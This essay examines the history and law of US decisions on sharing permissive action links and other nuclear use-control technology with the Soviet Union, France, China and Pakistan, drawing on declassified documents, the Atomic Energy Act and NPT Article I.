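# Whether to share nuclear use-control technology with other nuclear-armed states

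## What nuclear use-control technology is and what sharing it means

Nuclear use control means the devices and procedures that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs around 1960, and President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Since then, American governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to help other nuclear-armed states lock their own weapons.

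An unauthorized nuclear explosion would endanger people far beyond the country that lost control of the weapon. Fallout crosses borders, and a government that saw a missile coming would have minutes to guess whether the launch was authorized. A good lock on a foreign warhead therefore protects Americans too. Yet the United States, which developed the lock, has often kept it to itself. It shared the idea with the Soviet Union, guided French scientists in their own work and cooperated with Russia on warhead security, but it withheld the technology from China and Pakistan.

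Sharing nuclear use-control technology seems less strange once it is clear what would be shared. "Sharing the locks" can mean anything from describing them in a speech to shipping equipment, and a lock from 1962 reveals far less about the weapon it is fitted to than a modern one does.

### Use control, weapon safety and physical security

Use control is easily confused with safety and security, but each of the three guards against something different. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an internal history of the American laboratory that developed PALs, treats them as separate disciplines.

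Nuclear weapon safety is about accidents. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, gives the American standard. Until a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance that it detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in ordinary conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. A sensor such as an accelerometer can help by keeping the arming circuit from working until it detects the forces of a real launch, which a fire in a truck carrying the warhead would not produce.

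Physical security uses fences, guards, alarms, vehicles and personnel checks to keep people away from the weapon. A sensor on a perimeter fence, for example, gives the guards more time to respond. The American rule is to deny access and, if that fails, to take whatever action is needed to get the weapon back at once. The same handbook treats the two-person rule as part of physical security. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present, and each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized act. The rule works against rogue insiders as well as intruders, and it needs no technology.

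Use control is designed for cases where physical security has failed or the threat is an insider. The standard example is the permissive action link (PAL), which Sandia Lab News, the laboratory's own newspaper, describes as an engineered barrier against someone who has already got hold of a weapon. There are other methods. Crews of American land-based missiles cannot launch without a code that reaches them from outside. A military can also remove a vital component from the weapon system and store it elsewhere until the order comes. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual, lists this method alongside the electronic ones. A state without PALs may therefore still have some form of use control.

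Safety devices and use-control devices in nuclear weapons can look alike, but they guard against different things. Many American weapons contain a safety switch that opens only for one unusual pattern of pulses, which a lightning strike or short circuit is unlikely to produce. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin 2004), a set of slides by a computer scientist who pieced the subject together from open sources, points out that this pattern is not secret. It doesn't have to be, because the switch only guards against accidents. A permissive action link (PAL) has to stop a person who is deliberately trying to use the weapon without authorization, so it works only if that person doesn't know the code.

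In practice, use control and safety overlap. The 1996 manual calls them "inseparable" because engineers must check that a lock meant to stop a thief does not make an accident more likely. The launch sensor is a safety device, but it also makes a stolen warhead harder to set off on the ground. For sharing, the clearer distinction is between physical security and these two. One country can sell another fences and train its guards without knowing anything about its warheads, but detailed discussion of safety devices or locks soon turns to what is inside the weapon.

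### What a PAL does, and how PALs changed

A PAL is a lock that keeps the people holding a nuclear weapon from arming it without a code. The unit that holds the weapon can guard, move and maintain it, but does not have the code. If the President authorizes use, higher authority releases the code and the crew enters it. This allows the weapon to be armed but does not fire it.

The United States wanted that condition first of all because of its allies. By the early 1960s it had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, PALs were meant to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's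 *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

According to Bellovin, many officers disliked the idea because they resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that a lock might jam in wartime. The generals came to accept locks because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it.

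Some of the first devices were mechanical combination locks. Category A, the first to carry a letter, was an electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code, used on missiles such as the Pershing. The crew entered the code from a portable box. Bellovin quotes a once-secret passage about the equipment's "limitations" from the papers behind Kennedy's order. According to the passage, the locks would give "probably decisive" protection against a lone madman but would only deter a military unit holding the weapon in a crisis.

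Later models closed much of that gap:

- Category B did the same job as Category A with newer parts, and an aircrew could work it from the cockpit.
- Category C went to six digits and locked up after a limited number of wrong tries.
- Category D accepted several codes, so that commanders could unlock some weapons and leave others shut. Further codes could put a weapon into training mode or disable it.
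- Category F has a twelve-digit code, and repeated wrong entries disable the weapon as well as locking it.

Some American weapons have protections in addition to the code. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A command disablement system lets the people holding the weapon make it unusable without an explosion. According to the Department of Defense handbook, not every weapon has every feature.

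Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection this technology gives. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, thought a skilled person could get past the early PALs with difficulty, but probably not past Category F. The Pentagon's manual uses more cautious wording, describing measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

The United States also took a long time to lock its own arsenal. Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, that half of all PALs in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks, and that missile submarines got a use-control system only by 1997. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has replied that no such code was ever used to enable a Minuteman, which does not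 quite contradict him. If Blair is right, the locks provided very little use control. A state that shares locks with another state cannot make the recipient's armed forces take them seriously.

The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) still described PALs as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls". (The archive's date must be slightly too early, since the paper mentions the Department of Energy, which began in 1977.) A supplement of that sort is easy to talk about because it can be explained without explaining the weapon it locks.

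A Category F device is closer to the immobilizer in a modern car. Its parts sit deep in the weapon and act on things the weapon needs to work, so fully explaining the lock means explaining part of the warhead. An engineer building the same protection into a foreign warhead has to understand that warhead too. Both sides therefore face an information risk that recurs in nearly every later case, because explaining or accepting a protective device may reveal secrets or weaknesses of their own weapons.

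American secrecy rules reflect the danger. The Department of Energy (2010), in an order on use-control information, puts the most sensitive details into two categories, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, and limits access to people who need them for their jobs. The test is whether the information could significantly help an adversary "obtain an unauthorized nuclear detonation" or "deny the authorized use" of a weapon. Someone who understands a weapon's lock well enough may be able to stop its owner from opening it, and a rival government might find that more useful than a way to open it.

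The locks that are easiest to explain protect least. A simple coded switch would guard a foreign weapon against one disturbed officer, but protecting it against a mutinous unit or a well-equipped thief with time to work requires an integrated lock, the type governments least want to discuss.

### What one state can give another

Under the NATO arrangement, the United States put its own locks on its own weapons, partly as a precaution against the host country. It kept the codes, and American units held the weapons until an order released them, even where allied forces were to deliver them. Sharing in the sense that matters here is different, because the United States would be helping a state such as France or Pakistan lock weapons that state owns. The other state would choose the codes and could leave the locks open.

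Help of this kind comes in five main forms. The list runs roughly from the least technical content to the most.

1. **The bare idea.** One government tells another that coded locks exist, that they work and why it thinks them worth having. The listener's engineers learn that the problem has a solution, and nothing about how to build it. Much of what advocates of openness ask for today could stop at this level. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), a think-tank brief, urges nuclear-weapon states to consider being more open about the mechanisms that keep their weapons safe, secure and reliable.

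2. **Operating procedures.** These include the two-person rule, the screening of staff, the custody of codes and the separate storage of parts. They can do a great deal of good without any new hardware. The United States already publishes them in outline, so a foreign officer can read the general form of the two-person rule in the Pentagon's handbook. What the handbook cannot supply is practice in running such a system, or a commander willing to put up with the inconvenience.

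3. **Comments on the recipient's own design.** The recipient's scientists describe what they are building, and the other side's scientists tell them whether they are on the right track. The usual name for this is negative guidance. Most of the disclosure comes from the recipient, which has to lay its design open to foreign experts. But the experts give something away as well, since a "no" from someone who has solved the problem narrows the search.

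4. **Technical designs.** Drawings, specifications and software let the recipient copy a device or adapt it. They also let it study how the giver's own locks work. In the United States much of this material is Restricted Data, the legal category for information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Even a complete set of drawings may not be enough, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody can fully write down and that passes mainly through working together.

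5. **Finished hardware.** The recipient gets a working device and need not learn to make one. It still has to join the device to its own warhead, which means either telling the supplier a good deal about that warhead or learning a good deal about the device. And it has to trust a sealed component from a foreign government inside its most important weapons.

The levels are not in strict order of danger. A sealed box could reveal less than a set of drawings, as long as nobody opens it. Comments on a design expose the recipient more than a gift of drawings would. The levels also overlap. A long conversation about procedures can drift into design, and experts who intend only to say "no" may end up explaining why.

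Help with physical security is related to sharing use-control technology but separate from it. Armoured vehicles, fences, alarms and guard training can make a warhead much harder to steal, but they do not stop a person who already has the warhead from using it. A government can therefore truthfully say that it helped another state secure its arsenal even if it shared nothing about locks.

The American record includes four recipients or would-be recipients: the Soviet Union and its successor Russia, France, China and Pakistan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Soviet Union (1949), France (1960) and China (1964) qualify, as do the United States and Britain. Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty, first tested in 1998. It is therefore a non-nuclear-weapon state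 under the treaty's definition, even though it has a nuclear arsenal, and American lawyers have had to treat help for its weapons differently from help for the other three.

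## Telling the Soviet Union about the locks, 1961 to 1971

American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links while the devices were still new and most American weapons did not have them. They shared the idea, much of it in public, and gave some account of the procedures that went with it, but sent no drawings or equipment. They left Soviet engineers to decide whether to use it.

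The Soviet Union received the first hints about the locks in 1961. Giving such hints became deliberate policy after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island until Moscow agreed to remove them.

### What the missile crisis suggested about Soviet control

During the Cuban missile crisis, American strategic forces went to an alert level one step short of war. The Soviet Union never ordered a full alert of its missile forces. People in the Kennedy administration thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own command and control, the orders, communications and checks a government uses to direct its weapons. A leader who doubts that his crews will wait for orders has good reason to keep live warheads away from them, especially when everyone is frightened.

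This was a guess about Khrushchev's motives. He may have wanted to avoid provoking Washington, and he had few missiles that could reach the United States. But the guess was worrying enough to act on, because Kennedy had heard of more than 60 incidents involving American nuclear weapons and had no reason to think the Soviet armed forces handled theirs more safely.

Later evidence suggests that Soviet control in Cuba was tighter than Americans feared. On 8 September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliev, the commander on the island, use nuclear weapons on his own authority, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, declined to sign it. Pliev could not have the warheads released from storage, where his troops kept them apart from the missiles. On 22 and 25 October Malinovsky cabled him that any use without Moscow's explicit authorization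 was forbidden. These instructions were obeyed, but control depended on instructions alone, and Malinovsky could have changed them in September by signing the order.

The same was true of Soviet weapons elsewhere. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Soviet military at first controlled its nuclear weapons through the ordinary chain of command. An order to use them would include an authorization code, which the unit compared with one that the General Staff had distributed in advance. The crew could use the code to check that an order was genuine, but the code did nothing to the weapon itself. Soviet weapons did not yet have blocking devices like the American locks, so a disobedient crew could skip the comparison.

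There was even less to stop a crew at sea from using nuclear weapons. Podvig writes that when a ship took on nuclear torpedoes or early naval missiles, custody passed to the crew, so the people able to fire the weapons were aboard with them, far from anyone who could overrule them. Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba in October 1962 with a nuclear torpedo each. If American officials had known this at the time, they would have found it a better argument for locks than the alert that never happened.

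### From a magazine article to Dubrovnik

In 1961, before Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article on the control of nuclear weapons, written with help from the Pentagon. The magazine was one of the most widely read in the United States. Soviet diplomats could have learned from the article that the Americans were worried about unauthorized use and were working on the problem.

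A magazine article might not reach Soviet leaders, and after the missile crisis Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to make sure they knew about the locks. The job went to John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor and one of McNamara's senior aides. On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the crisis ended, McNaughton described the American system in general terms at an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Officials also drew the speech to the attention of Soviet diplomats, who might otherwise have taken it for publicity about American precautions.

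In 1963, American scientists explained the locks to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, reportedly with the Kennedy administration's approval. The Pugwash meetings, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control as individuals, though everyone assumed the Soviet delegates came with their government's approval. The Americans had another opportunity at a meeting in Chicago the same year. According to some accounts, they also used a film about the two-person rule.

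The date, place and audience of McNaughton's speech are known, but the accounts of the private talks are second-hand and leave unclear how many questions the Soviet scientists asked or how fully the Americans answered. These details matter because a listener can learn much more by asking what happens when a lock jams, or who keeps the codes when communications fail, than by hearing in a prepared speech that the lock exists.

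Still, a speech suited the purpose because Moscow did not have to reply. Accepting a formal offer would have meant admitting that Soviet weapons needed better control. Soviet engineers could instead take up the idea without saying where it came from and build the device without American involvement.

The drawback was that the United States could not find out whether the Soviet Union had acted on its advice. It had no right to ask, and the Soviet government did not have to tell anyone if it fitted locks.

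### The objections inside the government

Some officials thought that telling Moscow about the locks might make the next crisis more dangerous. If Soviet leaders had held their missiles back in October 1962 because they feared losing control of them, that fear had helped the United States, and locks would remove it. A leader who knew that no crew could arm a warhead without a code from Moscow could mount warheads on missiles and keep the whole force ready to fire. He could do so early in a crisis, when an alert on one side is most likely to trigger an alert on the other. The United States would then have reduced the risk of an unauthorized launch but would face an opponent better prepared to launch deliberately.

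This was a serious objection, and American experience supported it. American generals had come to accept the locks partly because locked weapons could be deployed nearer the front, and Soviet generals had no obvious reason to think differently.

The objection wrongly assumed that the Soviet caution of 1962 would last. The Soviet Union was building more missiles, and newer types took less time to prepare. It was also sending more of its warheads to sea, where crews already had custody of them. Sooner or later it would keep many weapons ready, whether or not its leaders trusted the people in charge of them. The United States would then face an alert Soviet force with or without locks, and would much prefer one with locks. For the few years before that happened, the objection still mattered, because locks might lead the Soviet Union to raise its alert level sooner.

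Officials also feared a backlash at home. The administration had just confronted the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida, and now it proposed to help the same government manage its nuclear weapons. Officials could answer that a lock only prevents use, but that would take longer to explain than an accusation of helping the enemy. This was another reason to prefer a general speech about American practice. McNaughton gave it in public, so nobody could expose it as a secret deal.

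As far as the surviving accounts show, the deciding factor was a belief that both countries would be safer if Soviet political leaders had firm central control of their weapons. An unauthorized attack by a Soviet officer could destroy an American city as completely as an attack ordered by Khrushchev.

The risk was also low, since a general account of the early locks revealed almost nothing about the warheads. Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist whose work on deterrence had shaped much of the American thinking about accidental war, said in remarks that *Newsweek* reported in 1969 that the concept is easy to grasp. Someone who has heard that a weapon can be designed not to arm without a code held elsewhere already understands most of it, and a competent engineer can begin from there.

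Schelling's remark helps explain why officials thought a hint would be enough, but it also makes the hint look less valuable. Soviet engineers used combination locks and coded orders like everyone else, so they might have thought of such a simple idea without help. Building a lock that works after years in a cold bunker and resists a soldier with tools is much harder than grasping the concept, and McNaughton's speech offered Soviet designers no help with that.

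Within two years, presidential advisers were considering going further. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee on nuclear proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In 1965 it concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union develop safety devices for their weapons, along with a second item that censors deleted before releasing the text. A committee member later recalled that the group had discussed providing PALs to other nuclear states, so the deleted words may well refer to them. If so, the committee was willing to consider helping America's main opponent lock its weapons less than three years after the missile crisis. No transfer of lock designs to Moscow is known to have followed.

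### Whether Soviet weapons got locks, and why

By the mid-1980s there was reasonable evidence that the Soviet Union had locks of its own. Stephen Meyer, an MIT political scientist who specialized in the Soviet armed forces, wrote in 1985 that the Soviets had put PALs on their theatre nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for a war in Europe or Asia. He thought their strategic weapons had comparable mechanical and electronic locks. Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet land-based missile force until 1985, wrote that modern Soviet missile systems performed such functions automatically.

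Some confirmation came from the failed coup of August 1991, when hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and took his nuclear briefcase. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* distinguishes two sets of codes in the Soviet system. One set authorized the use of nuclear weapons, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, said soon after the coup that he had changed those codes while Gorbachev was out of action. Someone had to type the other set, the "enabling" codes, into the control system, in some cases at the launch site, before the missiles could be fired. Unlike the authorization codes of the early years, these codes act on the equipment.

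The evidence is better for some weapons than for others, because Tolubko and the newspaper were both describing missile systems. A lock in the launch controls stops a crew from firing without permission, but it may do nothing to stop a thief who removes the warhead. American PALs on short-range weapons were also meant to guard against theft. For Soviet short-range weapons, the main evidence is Meyer's, and he was an outsider studying a very secretive institution. Tolubko knew the facts but had an interest in telling foreigners that his missiles were under control.

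The locks also did not necessarily give Soviet civilians the control that Kennedy's officials had hoped they would have. According to The Moscow Times, having the authorizing codes was neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, and in that respect the military commanders had more power than the president. A lock gives power to whoever holds the codes, and in Moscow that seems to have been the General Staff as much as the party leader.

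The American hints may have led the Soviet Union to develop its own locks, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did. The order of events fits, since Soviet weapons had no blocking devices at first, the Americans described theirs in 1962 and 1963, and the Soviet Union had something similar by the 1980s. However, about two decades separate the Ann Arbor speech from Meyer's chapter and Tolubko's article, and the Soviet Union could have started on its locks at almost any point in between. According to second-hand reports, Tolubko acknowledged that the early American information arrived, but that doesn't show it changed a decision.

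Moscow had its own reasons to want tight control, and had little need for Americans to explain the danger of a general with an unlocked warhead. The Communist Party had always worried that officers might turn an army against it, and it put political officers in military units to watch them. Bellovin describes how the armed forces, the KGB security service and a political officer shared control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Malinovsky had refused to sign Pliev's order three months before McNaughton spoke.

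The Soviet Union might have needed persuading that a machine was the right solution, but the evidence is mixed. Bellovin writes that the United States offered it the technology in 1971 and that Soviet officials declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators in the talks of that period, remembered that the Americans never quite made an offer. They were prepared to provide information about PALs, but didn't because the Soviet side showed no interest. Graybeal's account is the safer one because he was there.

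Soviet officials did not want American help. Perhaps they still trusted people more than devices. Perhaps Soviet engineers already had a lock and saw no reason to discuss it, or the officials suspected that talking about locks would lead to talking about Soviet warheads. The first explanation counts against the idea that the hints of 1962 and 1963 had quickly changed Soviet practice, but the second is compatible with it.

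American officials appear to have demonstrated PALs to the British, who were much closer to them than the Russians were and had far less cause for suspicion, but the British chose not to adopt the system. Knowing about the lock was therefore not enough to make a government want one. If the Soviet Union did adopt locks, it was probably because its government feared its own forces more than the British government did.

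The evidence supports at most a modest American contribution. The hints may have led the Soviet Union to adopt locks a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. They may also have helped Soviet advocates of locks argue against generals who feared, as American generals once had, that a lock would fail in wartime. Or they might have made no difference. An internal Soviet document linking the decision to the American example would change this estimate, but the evidence usually cited for American influence is much weaker.

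### The 1971 agreement

The Soviet negotiators showed no interest in American locks, but they were willing to sign a promise about unauthorized use. The promise grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two countries had begun in 1969 to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which gives the text and a short history, reports that early discussions alongside the main talks showed that both sides were worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hot line between Washington and Moscow. Each group produced an agreement, and the two governments signed both in Washington on 30 September 1971.

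Most of the agreement on reducing the risk of war is about warning the other side. Each country must notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, and this could create such a risk. It must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory toward the other country. Urgent messages go mainly over the hot line.

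These duties apply once control has failed or seems to have failed. If a president saw one missile coming, a message from Moscow would at least give him a reason to wait, provided he believed it. The second article also requires the country whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This is easier if the weapon has a built-in means of disabling it, but the agreement does not require one.

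In the first article, each side undertakes to maintain its existing "organizational and technical arrangements" against accidental or unauthorized use of the nuclear weapons under its control, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". This wording covers both the Soviet preference for using people to watch other people ("organizational") and the American preference for locks ("technical"), so neither government had to adopt the other's method.

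The promise is weak because each country decides for itself whether its arrangements need improving, so the Soviet Union could keep it without fitting any locks. The article sets no standard, provides for no inspection and does not oblige either side to describe its arrangements. Another article commits the two governments to consult, by mutual consent, on carrying out the agreement, and they could have used these consultations to discuss locks. Still, the agreement has no expiry date, and by signing it the Soviet Union accepted that it could properly make promises to the United States about the control of its own nuclear weapons.

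## Legal barriers, and how help to France was fitted within them

American officials could tell the Soviet Union about locks without much legal trouble, because a general speech contains no secret weapons data. Talks between weapons engineers are harder to keep within the law. In 1971, the year of the accident agreement with Moscow, the Nixon administration was also preparing to discuss nuclear safety with France and had to consider two sets of rules. The U.S. Atomic Energy Act limits the weapons data the government may give any foreign state, including an ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits help to countries that do not count as nuclear-weapon states.

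American officials spent years working out how much they could tell French scientists, even though France should have been the easiest case, as an ally that counted as a nuclear-weapon state. For warheads, the most sensitive subject, they considered "negative guidance", which meant commenting on French ideas without handing over any American data.

### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. Its central category, Restricted Data, covers nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information on these subjects is in the category from the moment someone thinks of it until officials remove it. Engineering drawings of a modern PAL would almost certainly qualify, because so much of the lock is inside the warhead.

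Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the government may not exchange Restricted Data with another nation except as section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes. The commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy. Section 144 lists the permitted purposes, and Congress has added to them over the years, but has never added one for locks on foreign warheads.

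One clause allows exchanges on civil nuclear energy and on "health and safety", but Congress excluded any data on how to design or make weapons, which limits its use for warhead safety. Another clause lets the Department of Defense tell an ally what it needs to know to make defence plans, train its forces and build aircraft or missiles that can carry the weapons. This suited NATO, where allied crews trained with American weapons under American locks, but it was little use to an ally that wanted to lock its own warheads.

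Britain had such warheads. Its scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but the 1946 Act cut them off from American work, and Britain developed its own weapons separately. On 2 July 1958 Congress amended section 144 so that the two countries could work together again. It dropped a ban on telling allies anything important about the nuclear components of weapons, and it added a clause on exchanging data about the weapons themselves. Under that clause, which is still in the U.S. Code, the government may share warhead data only if:

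- the other nation needs the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons;
- it has already made "substantial progress" in developing them;
- it is contributing substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement with the United States;
- the President determines that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk; and
- the two governments have a formal agreement for cooperation, which must go before Congress.

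The United States and Britain signed their agreement the next day. Congress had written the "substantial progress" condition with Britain in mind. The committee responsible for the bill explained that knowing the theory and testing a few devices would not be enough. In 1958, France had not tested a device.

By the early 1970s France could meet that condition too, since it had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Its contribution to mutual defence was more debatable. France still belonged to the alliance, but in 1966 it had left NATO's military command and told American forces to leave its territory. A President could have decided that France qualified, negotiated an agreement like Britain's and taken it to Congress. The law therefore never banned help with French warheads outright, but it required an agreement that France didn't have. Getting one would have meant a public argument about whether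 France was still a reliable ally.

Officials also could not escape the Act by moving information into a less strict category. They can remove data that mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons from the Restricted Data category and protect it as ordinary defence information, usually called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the U.S. Code bars any foreign nation from receiving it without an agreement for cooperation. Much of what armed forces know about storing and deploying nuclear weapons belongs to this category, so the Act could restrict even a discussion limited to procedures. Officials needed no such agreement to share fully declassified information, like the material in McNaughton's speech, or military secrets that had never been nuclear data.

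In 1994 Congress opened the way to exchanges with Russia by adding another purpose to section 144. The President may now authorize sharing Restricted Data to help another nation control and account for its fissile material or atomic weapons, to verify a treaty, or to set international standards for classifying such data. He must find that sharing the data promotes the security of both countries without unreasonable risk. The clause does not name Russia. It still requires a formal agreement but drops the mutual-defence condition, which Russia could hardly have met.

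Whether the 1994 clause covers locks depends on what "the control of and accounting for atomic weapons" means. Congress probably meant custody and inventories, because the same words appear in the clause about fissile material, where they mean knowing how much there is and who has it. A supporter of sharing could still argue that a PAL is an obvious way of controlling a weapon. A President could safely rely on the clause to give Russia a system for tracking warheads, but would have to stretch its meaning to hand over a lock design.

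### The two duties in Article I

The treaty deals with the recipient's status, whereas the Act mainly protects American secrets. Anna Hood, a law professor at the University of Auckland, quotes Article I of the treaty in full in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026). The article places two duties on each nuclear-weapon state that has joined.

The ban on transfers covers giving nuclear weapons, "or control over such weapons", directly or indirectly to "any recipient whatsoever". That includes other nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may not give Britain a finished bomb.

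The ban on assistance covers a great many kinds of help, but only to non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state must not "in any way" act to "assist, encourage, or induce" such a state to make nuclear weapons or otherwise acquire them.

Article I's ban on transfers hardly applies to locks. A lock is not a nuclear weapon, and a state that fits one to its own warhead already controls the warhead. A lock does provide "control" in the sense of a "restraining or directing influence", a dictionary definition that Hood quotes, but on a Pakistani warhead it would strengthen Islamabad's hold over its own soldiers without giving Pakistan control over anyone else's weapons. If the Americans secretly kept a master code, some control would pass from Pakistan to the United States. Article I does not forbid that, though the possibility would give Pakistan a good reason to refuse the lock.

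The real dispute is over the ban on assistance, which depends first on who counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that first exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whether or not it has joined the treaty. France therefore qualified from the start, although it did not join until 1992. India and Pakistan tested too late to qualify and have never joined, but Article I bars help to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, including one outside the treaty. Henry Sokolski, who runs an American non-proliferation institute, accordingly calls India a "nonweapons state" in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), while noting its nuclear weapons tests in 1974 and 1998.

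### Whether a lock helps a state make weapons

Lawyers at the State Department concluded that helping Pakistan with locks could breach the treaty's ban on assistance. They reasoned that a government confident in its control over its weapons might build more of them, so the United States would be inducing Pakistan to manufacture them. Gregory Giles, an American defence analyst who wrote about making new nuclear arsenals safer, replied that such help would at most violate the spirit of the treaty, not its letter.

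The lawyers could cite the words "in any way" and the treaty's main purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Their account of how governments behave is also plausible, since locks had already made American generals more willing to deploy weapons near the front. If locks make an arsenal less worrying to keep, a government may choose a larger one.

Their reading is hard to apply consistently. Fences, guards and armoured trucks also make a large arsenal easier to keep, and the United States later helped Pakistan with physical security. In 2005 it also began negotiating civil nuclear cooperation with India. Critics objected that imported reactor fuel would leave India more of its own uranium for bombs. Supplying fuel contributes to bomb-making at least as directly as supplying locks does, yet Washington decided that its treaty obligations allowed the deal. To "induce" someone to do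 something also usually means offering a reason to do it. The United States would be offering locks to make Pakistan's existing weapons less dangerous, and any increase in their number would be an unwanted side effect.

Giles's reading fits the verbs in Article I better, because learning about the two-person rule teaches a Pakistani officer nothing about manufacturing a warhead. The treaty's purpose doesn't clearly count against this reading, since averting nuclear war is also among the aims in the preamble, and a lock directly serves that aim.

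But Pakistan is still making warheads, and "manufacture" covers new warheads as well as a country's first. Helping with a simple lock that soldiers attach to a finished weapon is easy to distinguish from helping with manufacture. But a lock that engineers build into a new warhead is part of the warhead, so helping to design it looks a lot like helping to make a nuclear weapon. Giles's argument is therefore strong for ideas and procedures but much weaker for the most effective locks.

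The Atomic Energy Act adds to the difficulty under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To share warhead data under the 1958 clause, the President must find that the recipient needs it to improve its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons. That finding was harmless for Britain, but making it for Pakistan would come close to admitting in writing that the United States was breaking Article I. The 1994 clause requires no such finding, but it probably does not cover lock designs.

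The table applies both readings to help with locks for four countries.

| Recipient | First test | Status under Article IX | State Department lawyers' reading | Giles's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | Ban on assistance does not apply | Ban on assistance does not apply |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | Ban on assistance does not apply | Ban on assistance does not apply |
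| Pakistan | 1998 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Forbidden if locks could lead it to build more weapons | Within the letter, perhaps against the spirit |
| India | 1974 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Forbidden if locks could lead it to build more weapons | Within the letter, perhaps against the spirit |

On either reading, the treaty does not bar help to China or France. But American officials later cited it when they refused to help China, and in 1973 the American defense secretary was not sure that it allowed help to France.

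No court is likely to settle the question. Hood applied the standard rules for interpreting treaties to the better-known dispute over whether NATO members without nuclear weapons may host American ones. She examined the ordinary meaning of the words, the negotiating history and more than fifty years of practice, and concluded that Articles I and II do not resolve it. Lawyers have studied locks far less, so an American government can find a respectable legal argument for sharing them or for refusing.

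### Safety talks with France

In the 1960s American policy was to give the French nuclear force no help. *US Nuclear and Strategic Delivery System Assistance to France* (1964), a directive that McGeorge Bundy issued for President Johnson, barred the government from aiding it. Nixon thought that France would keep its weapons whatever Washington did and that a better French force might even be useful. According to documents that the National Security Archive released in 2011, the French made the first approach in December 1969.

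Two programmes followed, one on missiles and one on nuclear safety, and the missile programme moved faster. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defense secretary, reviewed both at the beginning of 1973 in *US-French Relations*. American engineers had begun helping France in 1970 with propulsion, electrical systems and quality control for its existing missiles. Nixon limited this help in *National Security Decision Memorandum 103* (1971), which ruled out anything that would give France "a distinct new capability".

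Nixon had also approved the safety talks in 1970, but they began later than the assistance that improved French missiles because the administration first had to brief Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The talks were meant only to prevent accidents, but they touched on warheads, which the Atomic Energy Act and the committee's oversight covered. The missile assistance could start sooner because rocket motors fell outside both.

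The committee heard of the plans through a leak in April 1971, as Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the White House staff reported in *Follow-up on Military Cooperation with France* (1971). A week later Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reminded the departments in *Military Cooperation with France, NSDM's 103 and 104* (1971) that the decisions were secret, and told them to prepare what they would say if the help became public.

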